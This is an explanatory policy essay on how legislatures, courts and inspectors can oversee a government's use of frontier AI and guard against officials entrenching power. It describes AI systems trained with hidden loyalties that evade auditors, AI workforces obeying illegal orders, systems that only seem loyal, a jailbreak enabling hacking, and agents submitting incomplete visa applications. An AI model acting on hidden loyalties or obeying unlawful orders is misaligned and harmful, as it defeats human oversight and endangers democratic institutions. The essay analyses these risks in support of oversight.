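# How legislatures, courts and inspectors can oversee a government's own use of frontier AI

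## How officials could use frontier AI to entrench their power

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. Governments buy access to these models under contract, but a state could also take over a company that makes them or build its own. US officials already use them for desk work and military operations. Whoever directs these systems controls part of the state's power to watch, punish and fight. Oversight is meant to keep that person within the law and removable from office.

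Legislatures, courts and inspectors oversee the executive, which consists of the head of government, the ministries and agencies, the armed forces and the intelligence services. The legislature (in the United States, Congress, made up of the House and Senate) makes laws and approves spending. Courts decide whether officials have followed the law, and inspectors and auditors examine records and systems and report what they find. These bodies have to guard against entrenchment, in which officials use state power to make themselves hard to remove by elections, law or rival institutions.

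### The checks that already exist

Voters can dismiss an executive at the next election. Statutes define what its officials may do, the legislature can refuse money, and a court can order an official to stop. All of these checks depend on people to count the votes, withhold the funds and obey the court.

The executive's own staff are a less formal check on its power. Presidents and ministers act through soldiers, prosecutors, analysts and clerks, who may refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell a journalist about it. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe (2026) explains that their values and interests differ from the president's, they have their own duty to obey the law and the Constitution, and they lack many of the legal protections that a commander in chief enjoys. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, an essay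 he wrote with two other legal scholars, adds that the law protects the jobs of employees who refuse to break it, and that those who do break it may face prosecution under a later president. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, notes in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* that several South Korean commanders refused orders during the martial law crisis of December 2024.

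Leaks matter as much as refusals. The Lawfare essay lists the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib among the scandals that came out because insiders spoke. My Lai, where American soldiers killed Vietnamese villagers in 1968, also shows the limit of this check, since plenty of people carry out unlawful orders. The check depends on the chance that at least one of many subordinates will refuse or speak out, and that chance falls as fewer people are involved.

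Bureaucratic slowness also limits what leaders can do. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Alan Rozenshtein (2025) argues that the real limit on presidential power has always been practical. Drawing on his time as a Justice Department attorney, he describes a bureaucracy of nearly three million employees that no president can really govern. Information stays in separate offices, and career officials can delay an instruction, misread it or never hear of it.

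### How AI could take the place of supporters

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that relies on advanced AI in place of human supporters. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that such coups are a serious prospect, even in established democracies. They start by observing that even dictators depend on others. An army needs soldiers, a ministry needs staff and an economy needs workers, so everyone whose cooperation a ruler needs holds a little power.

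They then suppose that AI systems surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, and can also control robots able to replace soldiers. They estimate that if one such system needed no more computing power than a human brain, AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. Armies would adopt the systems for fear of falling behind rival armies, and governments would adopt them to gain efficiency or obedience. A leader would then no longer need the cooperation of people who might withhold it. They identify three risk factors that make this possibility dangerous: AI workforces loyal to leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to superior capabilities.

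An AI workforce could be openly loyal to the leader of an institution. Davidson and his co-authors do not expect this by default, because many people will press for systems that also follow the law and ethical norms. But leaders have reasons to want obedience even if they don't plan to seize power, and a head of state who is also commander in chief can present the demand as normal. Designers also have to deal with conflicts among laws, orders and moral rules, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities themselves disagree about what is legal. In one scenario from Forethought's 2025 report, an army trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state without clear guidance on which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out an illegal order.

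A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to serve one person or group. The paper's main concern here is company executives. A chief executive who had replaced human researchers with obedient AI systems could tell those systems to train a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could pass it on to their successors, including some that eventually run military equipment. An army may test what it buys carefully and still miss the loyalty, because it was trained in long before procurement began. Outside auditors may also miss it if they have weaker AI than the company or too little access to the model's internals and training data. The paper acknowledges that the deception researchers could train into models in 2025 was basic and easy to discover, and that hiding a loyalty in a prominent model would then have taken so much technical work that somebody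 would probably have noticed.

A few executives or officials could gain exclusive access to the best AI systems and hide how capable those systems are. If everyone had superhuman help with strategy and hacking, rival groups could still hold one another in check. But the number of frontier developers may shrink as training costs rise, as the leading developer's AI speeds up its own research, or as a government merges the projects into one. Inside each developer, security rules will let fewer people use the most dangerous capabilities, and automation will leave fewer researchers who need them. A head of state could use exclusive access to plan how to get obedient systems into the army, and a chief executive could use it to hide a system's secret loyalty from auditors.

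O'Keefe raises a similar worry about scale. A single wicked official can do only limited damage, but one AI system could eventually do the work of an entire bureaucracy, unrestrained by conscience or fear of prison. If a handful of systems could run most of a department, he argues, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of the department's head, which the US Constitution already submits to the Senate.

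Rozenshtein ties the point to the theory of the unitary executive, a doctrine in American constitutional law that all executive authority belongs to the president, who must therefore control everyone who exercises it. The Supreme Court has moved towards this view, but a president can attend to perhaps twenty or thirty issues and delegates the rest. A model trained on the president's speeches, orders and posts could check every memo in the government against his preferences and supply his "opinion" on a wetlands rule he has never heard of. Jason DiNapoli (2026) has since discussed how a model centred on the Oval Office would affect decisions and official records. Rozenshtein insists that all of this is possible with today's tools or those of the next few years. The risk factors in the coup argument, by contrast, all depend on systems far more capable than those of 2025.

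### Sudden seizure and gradual entrenchment

In a Forethought report, Davidson and his co-authors describe four military routes to a sudden seizure of power. Officials could deploy military systems that all answer to one person. A developer could plant secret loyalties in the systems, or an attacker with far superior hacking tools could take control of them. Somebody could also use automated design and manufacture to build a private force in secret. Only this last route does not require an army to have automated already. The plotters would not need the whole army. Davidson and his co-authors note that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

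Officials can also entrench their power gradually. An elected leader can stay within the political system while weakening the institutions that could remove him, which political scientists call democratic backsliding. AI reduces the labour that several familiar methods of doing this require. Surveillance, for example, has always needed watchers and analysts, but according to Rozenshtein, the Defense Department's video-analysis programme, Project Maven, lets 20 people do work that once took 2,000.

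Frontier AI also makes selective enforcement easier. The United States has more laws than its officials can enforce, so its courts presume that they should not review decisions not to enforce them. Once software can detect nearly every violation, scarce resources no longer explain whom officials pursue, and O'Keefe points out that a malicious government could systematically scrutinise its opponents while ignoring its allies. Rozenshtein also worries about even-handed enforcement, because legislators set harsh penalties expecting prosecutors to let minor cases go.

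The First Amendment does not restrict the US government's own speech, including propaganda. The practical limit on official messaging has been the cost of paying people to produce it, and AI removes most of that cost. Rozenshtein cites leaked documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose system monitors millions of posts a day and answers them with personalised messages.

Overseers have to treat sudden seizures of power and gradual entrenchment differently. A sudden seizure leaves a legislature no time to react, so any protection has to be built into the AI systems and the command structure before the army relies on them. Gradual entrenchment leaves time to react, but each step may be lawful and defensible on its own. It can also end in a seizure. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state with sole access to superhuman political and legal advice wins landslide elections and brings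 selective lawsuits against his opponents. He then launches a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, nobody can stop him.

### What present use supports

American forces already use frontier models in military operations. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in connection with such operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). It is harder to establish how the department has used frontier models in particular operations.

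On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal and Axios reported that the forces used Claude both to prepare for the raid and during it, through Anthropic's partnership with the data company Palantir. Tiền Phong's *Mỹ dùng công cụ trí tuệ nhân tạo trong chiến dịch*, which relayed the reports, noted that Claude's exact role was unclear and that neither the Pentagon nor the White House had confirmed the story. In September a federal appeals court's opinion recorded an Anthropic executive's concerns about a contractor's use of Claude in a "sensitive overseas military operation", which the court did not identify, according to Martinez's *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro* (2026). RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says the link to Maduro comes from press reports that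 Anthropic itself placed in the record. The court record therefore supports the use of Claude in some sensitive operation, but the evidence for its use in this raid still comes from journalists' sources.

The evidence on Iran is firmer because an official gave it under oath. In June 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that workflows in the Maven Smart System, a command and data-analysis platform, had enabled US forces to deploy over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. He also praised the "greatly increased operational efficiency" that came with a government version of Grok (Gungor, 2026, *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war*). Project Maven had first run on Claude, according to Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. Stanley credited the 2,000 targets to Maven's workflows, not to Grok alone. He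 also had a reason to stress how much the military needs Grok, because he made the statement to help defend xAI's data centre against a lawsuit over its gas turbines.

None of this shows AI replacing the people who can refuse. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* explains that the Maven tools flag points of interest for analysts and do not select targets by themselves. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports the military's assurance that humans make the final decisions. Still, 2,000 targets in 96 hours is about one every three minutes, which left very little time for anyone to object unless many officers reviewed targets in parallel. Both operations had foreign targets, so neither is evidence that an official has used AI to hold on to power at home.

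The nearest domestic example is the government's use of AI on its own staff. Rozenshtein reports that in 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify federal employees' replies to an email offering them resignation terms, and later used AI to assess whether their work was critical to the agency's mission. Adoption elsewhere in the government is broad. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* counts 3,611 AI uses in the federal inventory of April 2026, about half of them in operation or in pilot. But that count does not measure how much human judgement AI has displaced, and the Lawfare essay of May 2026 concedes that AI has yet to transform how the executive branch works.

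There is better evidence that officials resist limits set by a supplier. The Pentagon demanded "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, and his department ordered its products out of military systems. *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, in The National Law Review, recounts that a California court set aside one such designation in August and the appeals court in Washington upheld another in September. The Pentagon's demand leaves the executive to judge, at least at first, what the law allows, though it does not extend to obeying unlawful orders. Forethought's policy post notes that, under a recent executive order, parts of the US government get frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners, which weakly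 supports the exclusive-access argument.

The central part of the coup argument is still a forecast. It assumes that armies will replace soldiers with machines, which none has done. It also requires either hidden loyalties that auditors cannot find or a few people with capabilities far beyond everyone else's. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Euronews (*Inside the US's AI plans for defence and future warfare*, 2026) that researchers question whether AI models this flawed can succeed in any military setting. Those doubts offer limited reassurance, because the Pentagon has used the models anyway.

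### Objections to constraining government AI

Some critics think that private companies are the greater danger. Davidson and his co-authors partly agree. They rank the leaders of AI projects alongside heads of state and military officials as a risk, and above them when it comes to secret loyalties. Forethought's policy post says companies pose the same problem, but that governments are a special case because of their size and their monopoly on legitimate violence. A model secretly loyal to a company executive also becomes most dangerous once a government has installed it in ministries and weapons, so inspecting what the state buys helps address both dangers. The critics' objection still holds for a company that secretly builds its own robot force, which those inspections would miss.

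Others would put misaligned AI first, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The policy post rates the two risks as similarly important and says that far fewer people work on the abuse of power. That is one author's judgement, and nobody has a measure that would settle it. The post's stronger argument is that even a perfectly obedient system offers no protection against a coup planned by the person it obeys. The two risks also overlap. Forethought's 2025 report observes that plotters might rely on systems that only seem loyal and later lose power to them. Checking a system for secret loyalties also means checking it for hidden objectives of any kind.

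The objection about friction deserves more weight than defenders of the civil service usually give it. Officials who can stall an unlawful order can also stall a lawful one, and voters who elected a president to change policy can fairly complain when nothing happens. Automated decisions might also be more consistent and accurate than human ones, as Rozenshtein grants. He answers that expert dissent and professional independence may be what keeps a country from tyranny. Someone who accepts that may still want permits issued faster. O'Keefe would require special approval only for functions open to serious abuse, such as criminal investigation and domestic military deployment, and would leave the work of many agencies alone. An AI system can also carry out lawful instructions faster and refuse unlawful ones, which is the idea behind law-following AI. This is harder when people dispute whether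 an instruction is lawful, and a would-be autocrat will try to keep such disputes going.

Restraint might also make a democracy lose its lead over rivals. Forethought concedes in its policy post that protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition, and it favours safeguards that take little away from capability or adoption. The loss depends on the safeguard, and an army loses far less by keeping logs of what a system did than by giving up the system. Rivalry is also a reason for safeguards. It pushes armies to deploy systems before testing them properly, and a coup in the country with the best AI could give the plotters influence far beyond its borders.

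Safeguards may not hold against the person they are meant to stop. Davidson and his co-authors respond that many who seize power are opportunists, so removing easy openings would prevent many attempts. They add that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. The Anthropic dispute weakens this second argument, because the Pentagon could drop the supplier instead of rewriting its terms. Martinez reports that the Pentagon then expanded its contracts with OpenAI. A limit that rests on one company's contract therefore stops working once a competitor agrees to do the work without it.

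### Why overseers start at a disadvantage

Legislatures and courts depend on the executive for facts and for enforcement. The executive holds the contracts and the logs, and it decides what to classify. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls AI in national security a "double black box" because models that even their designers cannot fully explain sit inside programmes that officials keep secret. Rozenshtein, who borrows the term, adds that Congress relies on the executive for the information it needs to oversee the executive. Suppliers often lack this information too, because government contracts frequently forbid them to retain any data, according to Forethought's policy post. Committees of Congress may have had classified briefings on Venezuela and Iran. The public learned of Grok's role from an official only because the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had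 sued xAI over its turbines, and the court's account of Anthropic's concerns exists because the company sued over its own exclusion.

The executive also helps enact and enforce the laws that constrain it. A president can veto a bill that limits government AI, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. If the bill becomes law, the president's own officials carry it out, and they may read it narrowly or ignore it. The prosecutors who would charge an official with breaking it work for the Justice Department, as do the marshals who enforce federal court orders. Until now, compliance with a court order against a department has depended on many employees who had their own reasons to obey, but if software does their work, compliance will depend on whoever controls the software.

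## How to establish what the executive controls

Before a committee can oversee the executive's use of frontier AI, it needs a list of the models that officials can use, change or keep from others. It can start with contracts, but they leave a lot out. During 2026 the US government also arranged to receive models before release, decided for a time who could use two of them, and discussed taking shares in the companies that make them.

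The table lists forms of control under American law, roughly from weakest to strongest. Congress authorized several of these powers only in general terms, one of them decades before frontier models existed.

| Form of control | Legal source | Has Congress voted for it? | What Congress has a right to know | What an official gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase under contract | Procurement statutes and yearly spending laws | Yes, but seldom for a named model | Budget requests and spending records | Use of a model on the supplier's terms |
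| Early access | Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | No | The order contains no duty to report | A model that others lack, and a say in who gets it next |
| Priority orders | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Yes, for national defence in general | A yearly report on use of the act | A place ahead of other customers |
| Exclusion of a supplier | Procurement and supply-chain security laws | Yes, for security risks in general | Notice to certain committees | Pressure on a supplier to change its terms |
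| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Yes, but not for access to AI models | Licensing information, if a committee's chair or senior minority member asks | The power to decide who else may use a model |
| Super Intelligence Force | Presidential announcement and a charter | No | No known duty; it reports to the president and his chief of staff | A single channel for pressing companies |
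| Equity stake | Depends on the deal | Not for a stake in an AI developer | Depends on the deal | Anything from a dividend to votes on directors |
| Licensing by a department | A new statute | It would have to | Whatever the statute requires | The power to inspect a developer or stop it |
| Nationalization | Probably a new statute | It would almost certainly have to | Whatever the statute requires | Control over training, access and what the model refuses |

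The order is only approximate. A small shareholding without votes gives officials less control than one export-control letter.

### Contracts and early access

An agency that buys access to a model can use it on the supplier's terms, but the supplier keeps the model and can update or withdraw it. Congress approves the money, usually for a department or programme. The Defense Department can also use prototype agreements, which Congress has exempted from most procurement rules.

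A search for contracts with AI developers will miss models that the government uses through other companies' products. The forces that captured Maduro reportedly had access to Claude through Palantir, so the overseer has to ask contractors which models run inside their products. The overseer should also find out whether officials have a special version that answers requests the public version refuses, since it would let them do things other customers cannot.

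Since June 2026 the government has also had a procedure for getting models before their release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, established it. An executive order is a president's instruction to agencies and needs no vote in Congress. This one cites the president's authority under the Constitution and the laws in general, but names no statute for the early-access scheme.

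Under President Trump's AI executive order, agencies build a classified test of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and the developer and the government choose those partners together. An earlier outline would have given the government 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

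The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them as a period before public release. Trusted partners may get the model well before the public does, so the government could have it for more than 30 days before most people do.

The order leaves the conditions on use to a framework that officials were to draw up within 60 days. These conditions determine how much power early access brings. Officials who may only test a model learn what it can do and what they need to defend against. If they may also use it in operations, they have for some weeks a system that nobody outside its developer can match. An overseer should therefore ask for the conditions before asking for the test results.

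The White House has kept its framework for testing AI models secret. On 4 August it reviewed a draft with companies including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but it had no plans to publish the document, Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who took part. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that it had submitted its Astra model. In October two Democratic senators were still asking how far the industry had influenced the unpublished text, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

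Officials have a reasonable case for keeping the test itself secret, because a published measure of hacking skill could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. The case for keeping the rules on who may use a model and for what purpose secret is much weaker. Even if those rules were not published, officials could show them to committees in confidence.

Developers can stay out of the scheme. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client note, points out that those who take part still decide when to release their models. But the firm thinks the voluntary terms may end up in government contracts. Another law firm's blog, WSGR Data Advisor (2026), warns that a model labelled "covered" is a strong candidate for export controls, so a developer that volunteers a model for assessment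 may help the government decide to restrict it.

### Compulsion

On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the government used export controls against a frontier developer. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or to give any foreign person access to them, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said that it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. In a second letter on 26 June, the department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes both letters. The department lifted its restrictions on the two models on 30 June, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

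Officials had a security reason. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive had passed on a researcher's finding that a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) might let attackers use Fable 5 for hacking. Anthropic replied that the same jailbreak affected models already on the market for months.

Whether or not the warning justified the letter, a cabinet secretary ended up choosing who could use a frontier model inside the United States. Reddie reports that the second letter restored access for some customers, including major American firms and government agencies. For four days they could use Mythos 5 while other customers waited. This exclusive access arose without a vote and is the kind that worries Davidson and his co-authors, though nobody has shown that officials misused it.

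The department relied on two existing powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation also lets it require a licence when goods or software might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mondaq describes as novel the claims that an AI model is itself an item under these rules and that giving someone access to it is an export. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, treats the controls as unprecedented. When Congress passed the 2018 Act, it did not vote on who may log in to a model that never leaves an American data centre.

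The 2018 act lets the chair or the senior minority member of a responsible committee request information that the department has gathered under it, including licence applications. The minority can therefore request this information even when the majority does not want it.

The Defense Production Act gives the president a more direct way to obtain a company's services, by letting him require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them before others. For AI, this power would most clearly cover computing capacity or access to an existing model. It is less clear that officials could make a developer retrain a model to drop its refusals, because the Commerce Department's rules under the act let a company reject an order for something it does not supply.

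Another part of the act lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden used it in an October 2023 order that required developers to report large training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The reports went to the executive, so Congress would still have had to ask for them. Most of the act lapses unless Congress renews it, so an overseer should check the expiry date before assuming that one of its powers is available.

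Procurement law allows departments to exclude a supplier they judge a security risk, as Hegseth did with Anthropic. Excluding a company gives officials no new access to its models, but the threat of exclusion may persuade other suppliers to accept terms they would otherwise refuse.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will coordinate federal work on AI and answer to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its vice chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering office and the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are members, while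 David Sacks, the former AI czar, takes part from outside.

The Force has 120 days to report, so its deadline is about the start of February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. By mid-October it had held its first meeting and adopted a charter. It had also asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). It had not yet reported, and its known job was still to make recommendations. Clayton was considering a legal duty on developers to report incidents, and Scott Kupor, one of the vice chairs, discussed outside security audits whose results government officials could check, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force had no durable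 strategy authorized by Congress.

Clayton nevertheless talks as if the government already had authority over the companies. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he describes how Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. "We immediately told Anthropic," he recalled, to help those affected and prevent it from happening again. The request was sensible, but it also shows how an official can direct a developer without a formal order, because the company knows that the same administration controls its export licences and government contracts.

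An overseer who reads only the Force's charter will underestimate it, because its members bring the powers of their own offices. The list of controls should include any statutory power that a member could use on the Force's behalf. The Force's agenda is mostly about what companies and attackers might do. Hindustan Times lists civil liberties among the subjects of its report, and a committee could ask whether that includes the government's own use of AI.

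### Shares in AI companies

Trump told reporters on 5 June that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). Officials had by then held preliminary talks with AI companies about buying shares or sharing profits, according to Adam Thierer's essay for the R Street Institute, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own 50% of the large AI companies.

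The nearest precedent is the US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 9.9% of the company in return for grant money. Congress had approved the money for the chip industry but had not voted to make the government a shareholder. Intel's announcement described the stake as passive. The government got no board seat and no special right to information, and it promised to vote with the board on most matters.

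A stake on those terms in an AI developer would give an official almost no formal control over its models. But half the shares with ordinary voting rights would let the government block any decision that needed a majority. Overseers should check what voting rights, board seats and access to information come with a stake, not just its size.

Supporters of public ownership want to protect jobs and share wealth, and they also appeal to safety and security. Their economic argument is strongest if AI takes over a large part of paid work. Profits would then go to a small group of owners while many people lost their wages, and shares would give the public a claim that grows with the companies. Supporters can also argue that unelected company executives already make decisions about dangerous systems that affect everyone. A public owner could insist on safety work that competition discourages.

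Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalization through stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that markets reveal which ideas work by letting many firms try them. A government that owned part of the industry would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. He also fears for free speech. He thinks broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone could address the same concerns as nationalization.

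His alternative answers the argument about wealth better than the argument about safety. A tax can raise money for displaced workers without giving officials a vote in a company, although companies may find ways to shift their profits. But a tax doesn't change who decides whether a dangerous model is ready for release. General regulation could change that, but regulators need enough information and staff to keep up with developers, and a shareholder on the board may learn things sooner.

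Whether public ownership would help depends heavily on who votes the shares. If the president's appointees vote them, ownership gives the executive more power, because it could press a company through its board to build obedient models. A fund whose trustees answer to the legislature would spread that power, but it would make decisions more slowly and every appointment would be contested. Either way, the government would profit from a company that it also regulates and buys from, so it would have a reason to treat that company leniently and its competitors harshly. The dividends could also give the executive income outside the yearly spending laws.

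### Licensing and nationalization

A licensing system bars developers from building or releasing certain models without permission. Executive Order 14409 expressly does not create one. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* quotes Thierer's reply that the administration is building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. The phrase overstates what the order does, since developers can decline to take part, but it better describes what happened in June, when Anthropic's customers had to wait for the Commerce Department's consent.

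The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed in September 2026, would give a cabinet department powers of inspection and shutdown. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds people at most intellectual work. An act of Congress has advantages over a secret framework because legislators can debate the powers and require a report on every use of them. Inspectors with a right of entry would also learn facts that the public and most of Congress cannot get now.

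An official who wanted exclusive access to frontier AI could abuse a legal power to shut down developers. He could close one that refused his terms and leave a more cooperative one alone. Before voting for a law that grants this power, a committee should check whether the department can also inspect and stop the government's own AI systems, including classified ones. If it cannot, the law may leave the executive with the only systems of their kind.

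Nationalization gives the executive more control than any licence does. An owner can choose what a model learns and what it refuses, decide who may use it, and keep its abilities secret. A head of state who directed a nationalized developer could order that a model be trained to be secretly loyal to him, and there would be no company to object. Researchers on the project might refuse, but he could replace them.

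The legal obstacles in the United States are considerable. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and federal law forbids an agency to acquire a corporation to act as an agency unless a statute specifically authorises it. One gap to watch is the Military Selective Service Act, which lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. Congress wrote that provision for factories and mines, and it is uncertain whether a court would apply it to a data centre or the model running there.

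### Why the list goes wrong

Overseers are most likely to go wrong by assuming that a step described as voluntary involved no government influence. On 26 June, while Anthropic was still under export controls, another developer showed the government its next models and then released them first to a small group of partners. It did this at the government's request. According to Mondaq, it had shared the partners' names with the government and called the arrangement a short-term step. A committee that asked only for binding orders would have found none, even though officials had influenced who got a frontier model and when. The warning sign is that a company delays or narrows a release after talking to officials, but no agency has a directive on file.

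A list can also be accurate in every entry without showing how much control the entries add up to. Armed services committees follow military contracts, while other committees handle export controls and the Force answers to the White House. Suppose the executive has a contract with a developer, sees its models early, controls its exports and owns a tenth of its shares. Each arrangement may look modest to the committee that knows about it. Together they could give officials most of the practical control that nationalization would bring, without a vote in Congress.

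A list arranged by model makes such combinations visible. For every frontier model in government hands, the overseer should record which offices can use it and for what, who can change it, and whether officials can stop others from using it. Each entry should also give the legal authority and its end date. The list needs frequent updates. Access to Mythos 5 changed three times between 12 and 30 June, so an annual inventory could have missed all three changes.

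## How to obtain the facts about government AI use

Beyond a list of models and powers, a committee needs contract terms, instructions to staff, test results and the accounts of people who took part to learn how officials used them. Committees usually start with what agencies have already published, then ask for more, and compel disclosure only when asking fails. Asking first takes time, but it helps the committee if the dispute reaches a court, because judges prefer the legislature and the executive to negotiate.

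### Inventories and required reports

The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires federal agencies to keep a public inventory of their AI uses for five years. An entry usually gives a system's purpose and stage of development, but rarely shows what the model will refuse or who approved it. Intelligence agencies are exempt and the Defense Department does not have to list individual uses, so the inventory is least complete for the agencies where officials could do the most harm. It is more useful for civilian agencies, such as those that handle taxes or immigration. A committee can compare two editions and ask about any entry that has been removed or has moved from pilot to daily use.

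Congress can also require reports by statute. Since its 2025 edition, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defence policy, has required an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. How much such a report reveals depends on how the law defines its terms. The weapons report may not cover Maven, which the military describes as a tool that flags points of interest for an analyst. Departments also deliver reports late, and they face no penalty unless Congress imposes one. Congress did so in the NDAA for 2026, which withheld a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until the department handed over video of strikes on boats.

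### Letters, hearings and resolutions of inquiry

A letter is the easiest way to ask a specific question, though an official who ignores one usually breaks no law. Often its first purpose is to stop records from disappearing. On 4 November 2026, the day after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats wrote to the head of AmeriCorps, the federal volunteering agency. They pointed out that concealing or destroying federal records can bring up to three years in prison and asked for a written assurance by 18 November that the agency's records were safe. A similar letter about AI should name the records it covers, such as prompts, outputs, officials' standing instructions to a model, and drafts of the supplier's terms. Otherwise an agency may keep the contract but let the conversations with the model be deleted, and the supplier may have no copy.

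Requests from minority members carry less weight. *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that the White House counsel, Will Scharf, told several senior Democrats in November that their demands were not committee requests because they did not yet chair any committee. The minority has a firmer basis in an old statute that requires agencies to answer requests from any seven members of the House oversight committee or any five members of its Senate counterpart. Agencies have resisted the statute, and in 2023 the Supreme Court vacated a ruling that had let members sue under it.

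Hearings let members follow up an evasive answer in public, but their value depends on who testifies. On 16 November Scharf told agencies to get approval from his own office and from the White House Office of Legislative Affairs before any employee agrees to testify. Sheppard's *The Stiff Arm Is Out Already* (2026), from another law firm, describes double approval for every witness as unprecedented in modern times and predicts that oversight will slow drastically. Holland & Knight's *Between A Rock And A Hard Place* (2026) points out that earlier administrations also consulted the White House about testimony. The written rule goes further by letting two offices veto any agency witness. A committee that asks for the engineer who configured a model may get a political appointee who has never used it. The rule covers only agencies and their staff, so the committee can still call former officials,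 company employees and outside experts.

The House can also pass a resolution of inquiry, which requests facts from the president or directs a department head to supply them. It has no force in court, but if the responsible committee does not act on it within 14 legislative days, any member can try to force a vote of the whole House. This works only while the majority allows it. In spring 2025 members used a resolution of inquiry, H. Res. 286, to seek information about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). At the end of April the Republican majority voted not to count any day before October towards the 14, which removed the deadline for all such resolutions.

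### Subpoenas and executive privilege

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. *New Majority, New Scrutiny* (Baker Botts, 2026) explains that many committee chairs can issue one without a committee vote under current House rules, though the new House may revise those rules after it convenes on 3 January 2027. The inquiry must serve a legislative purpose. Holland & Knight think this requirement barely limits investigations of contractors, since Congress can pass laws about what contractors do and how the executive uses them.

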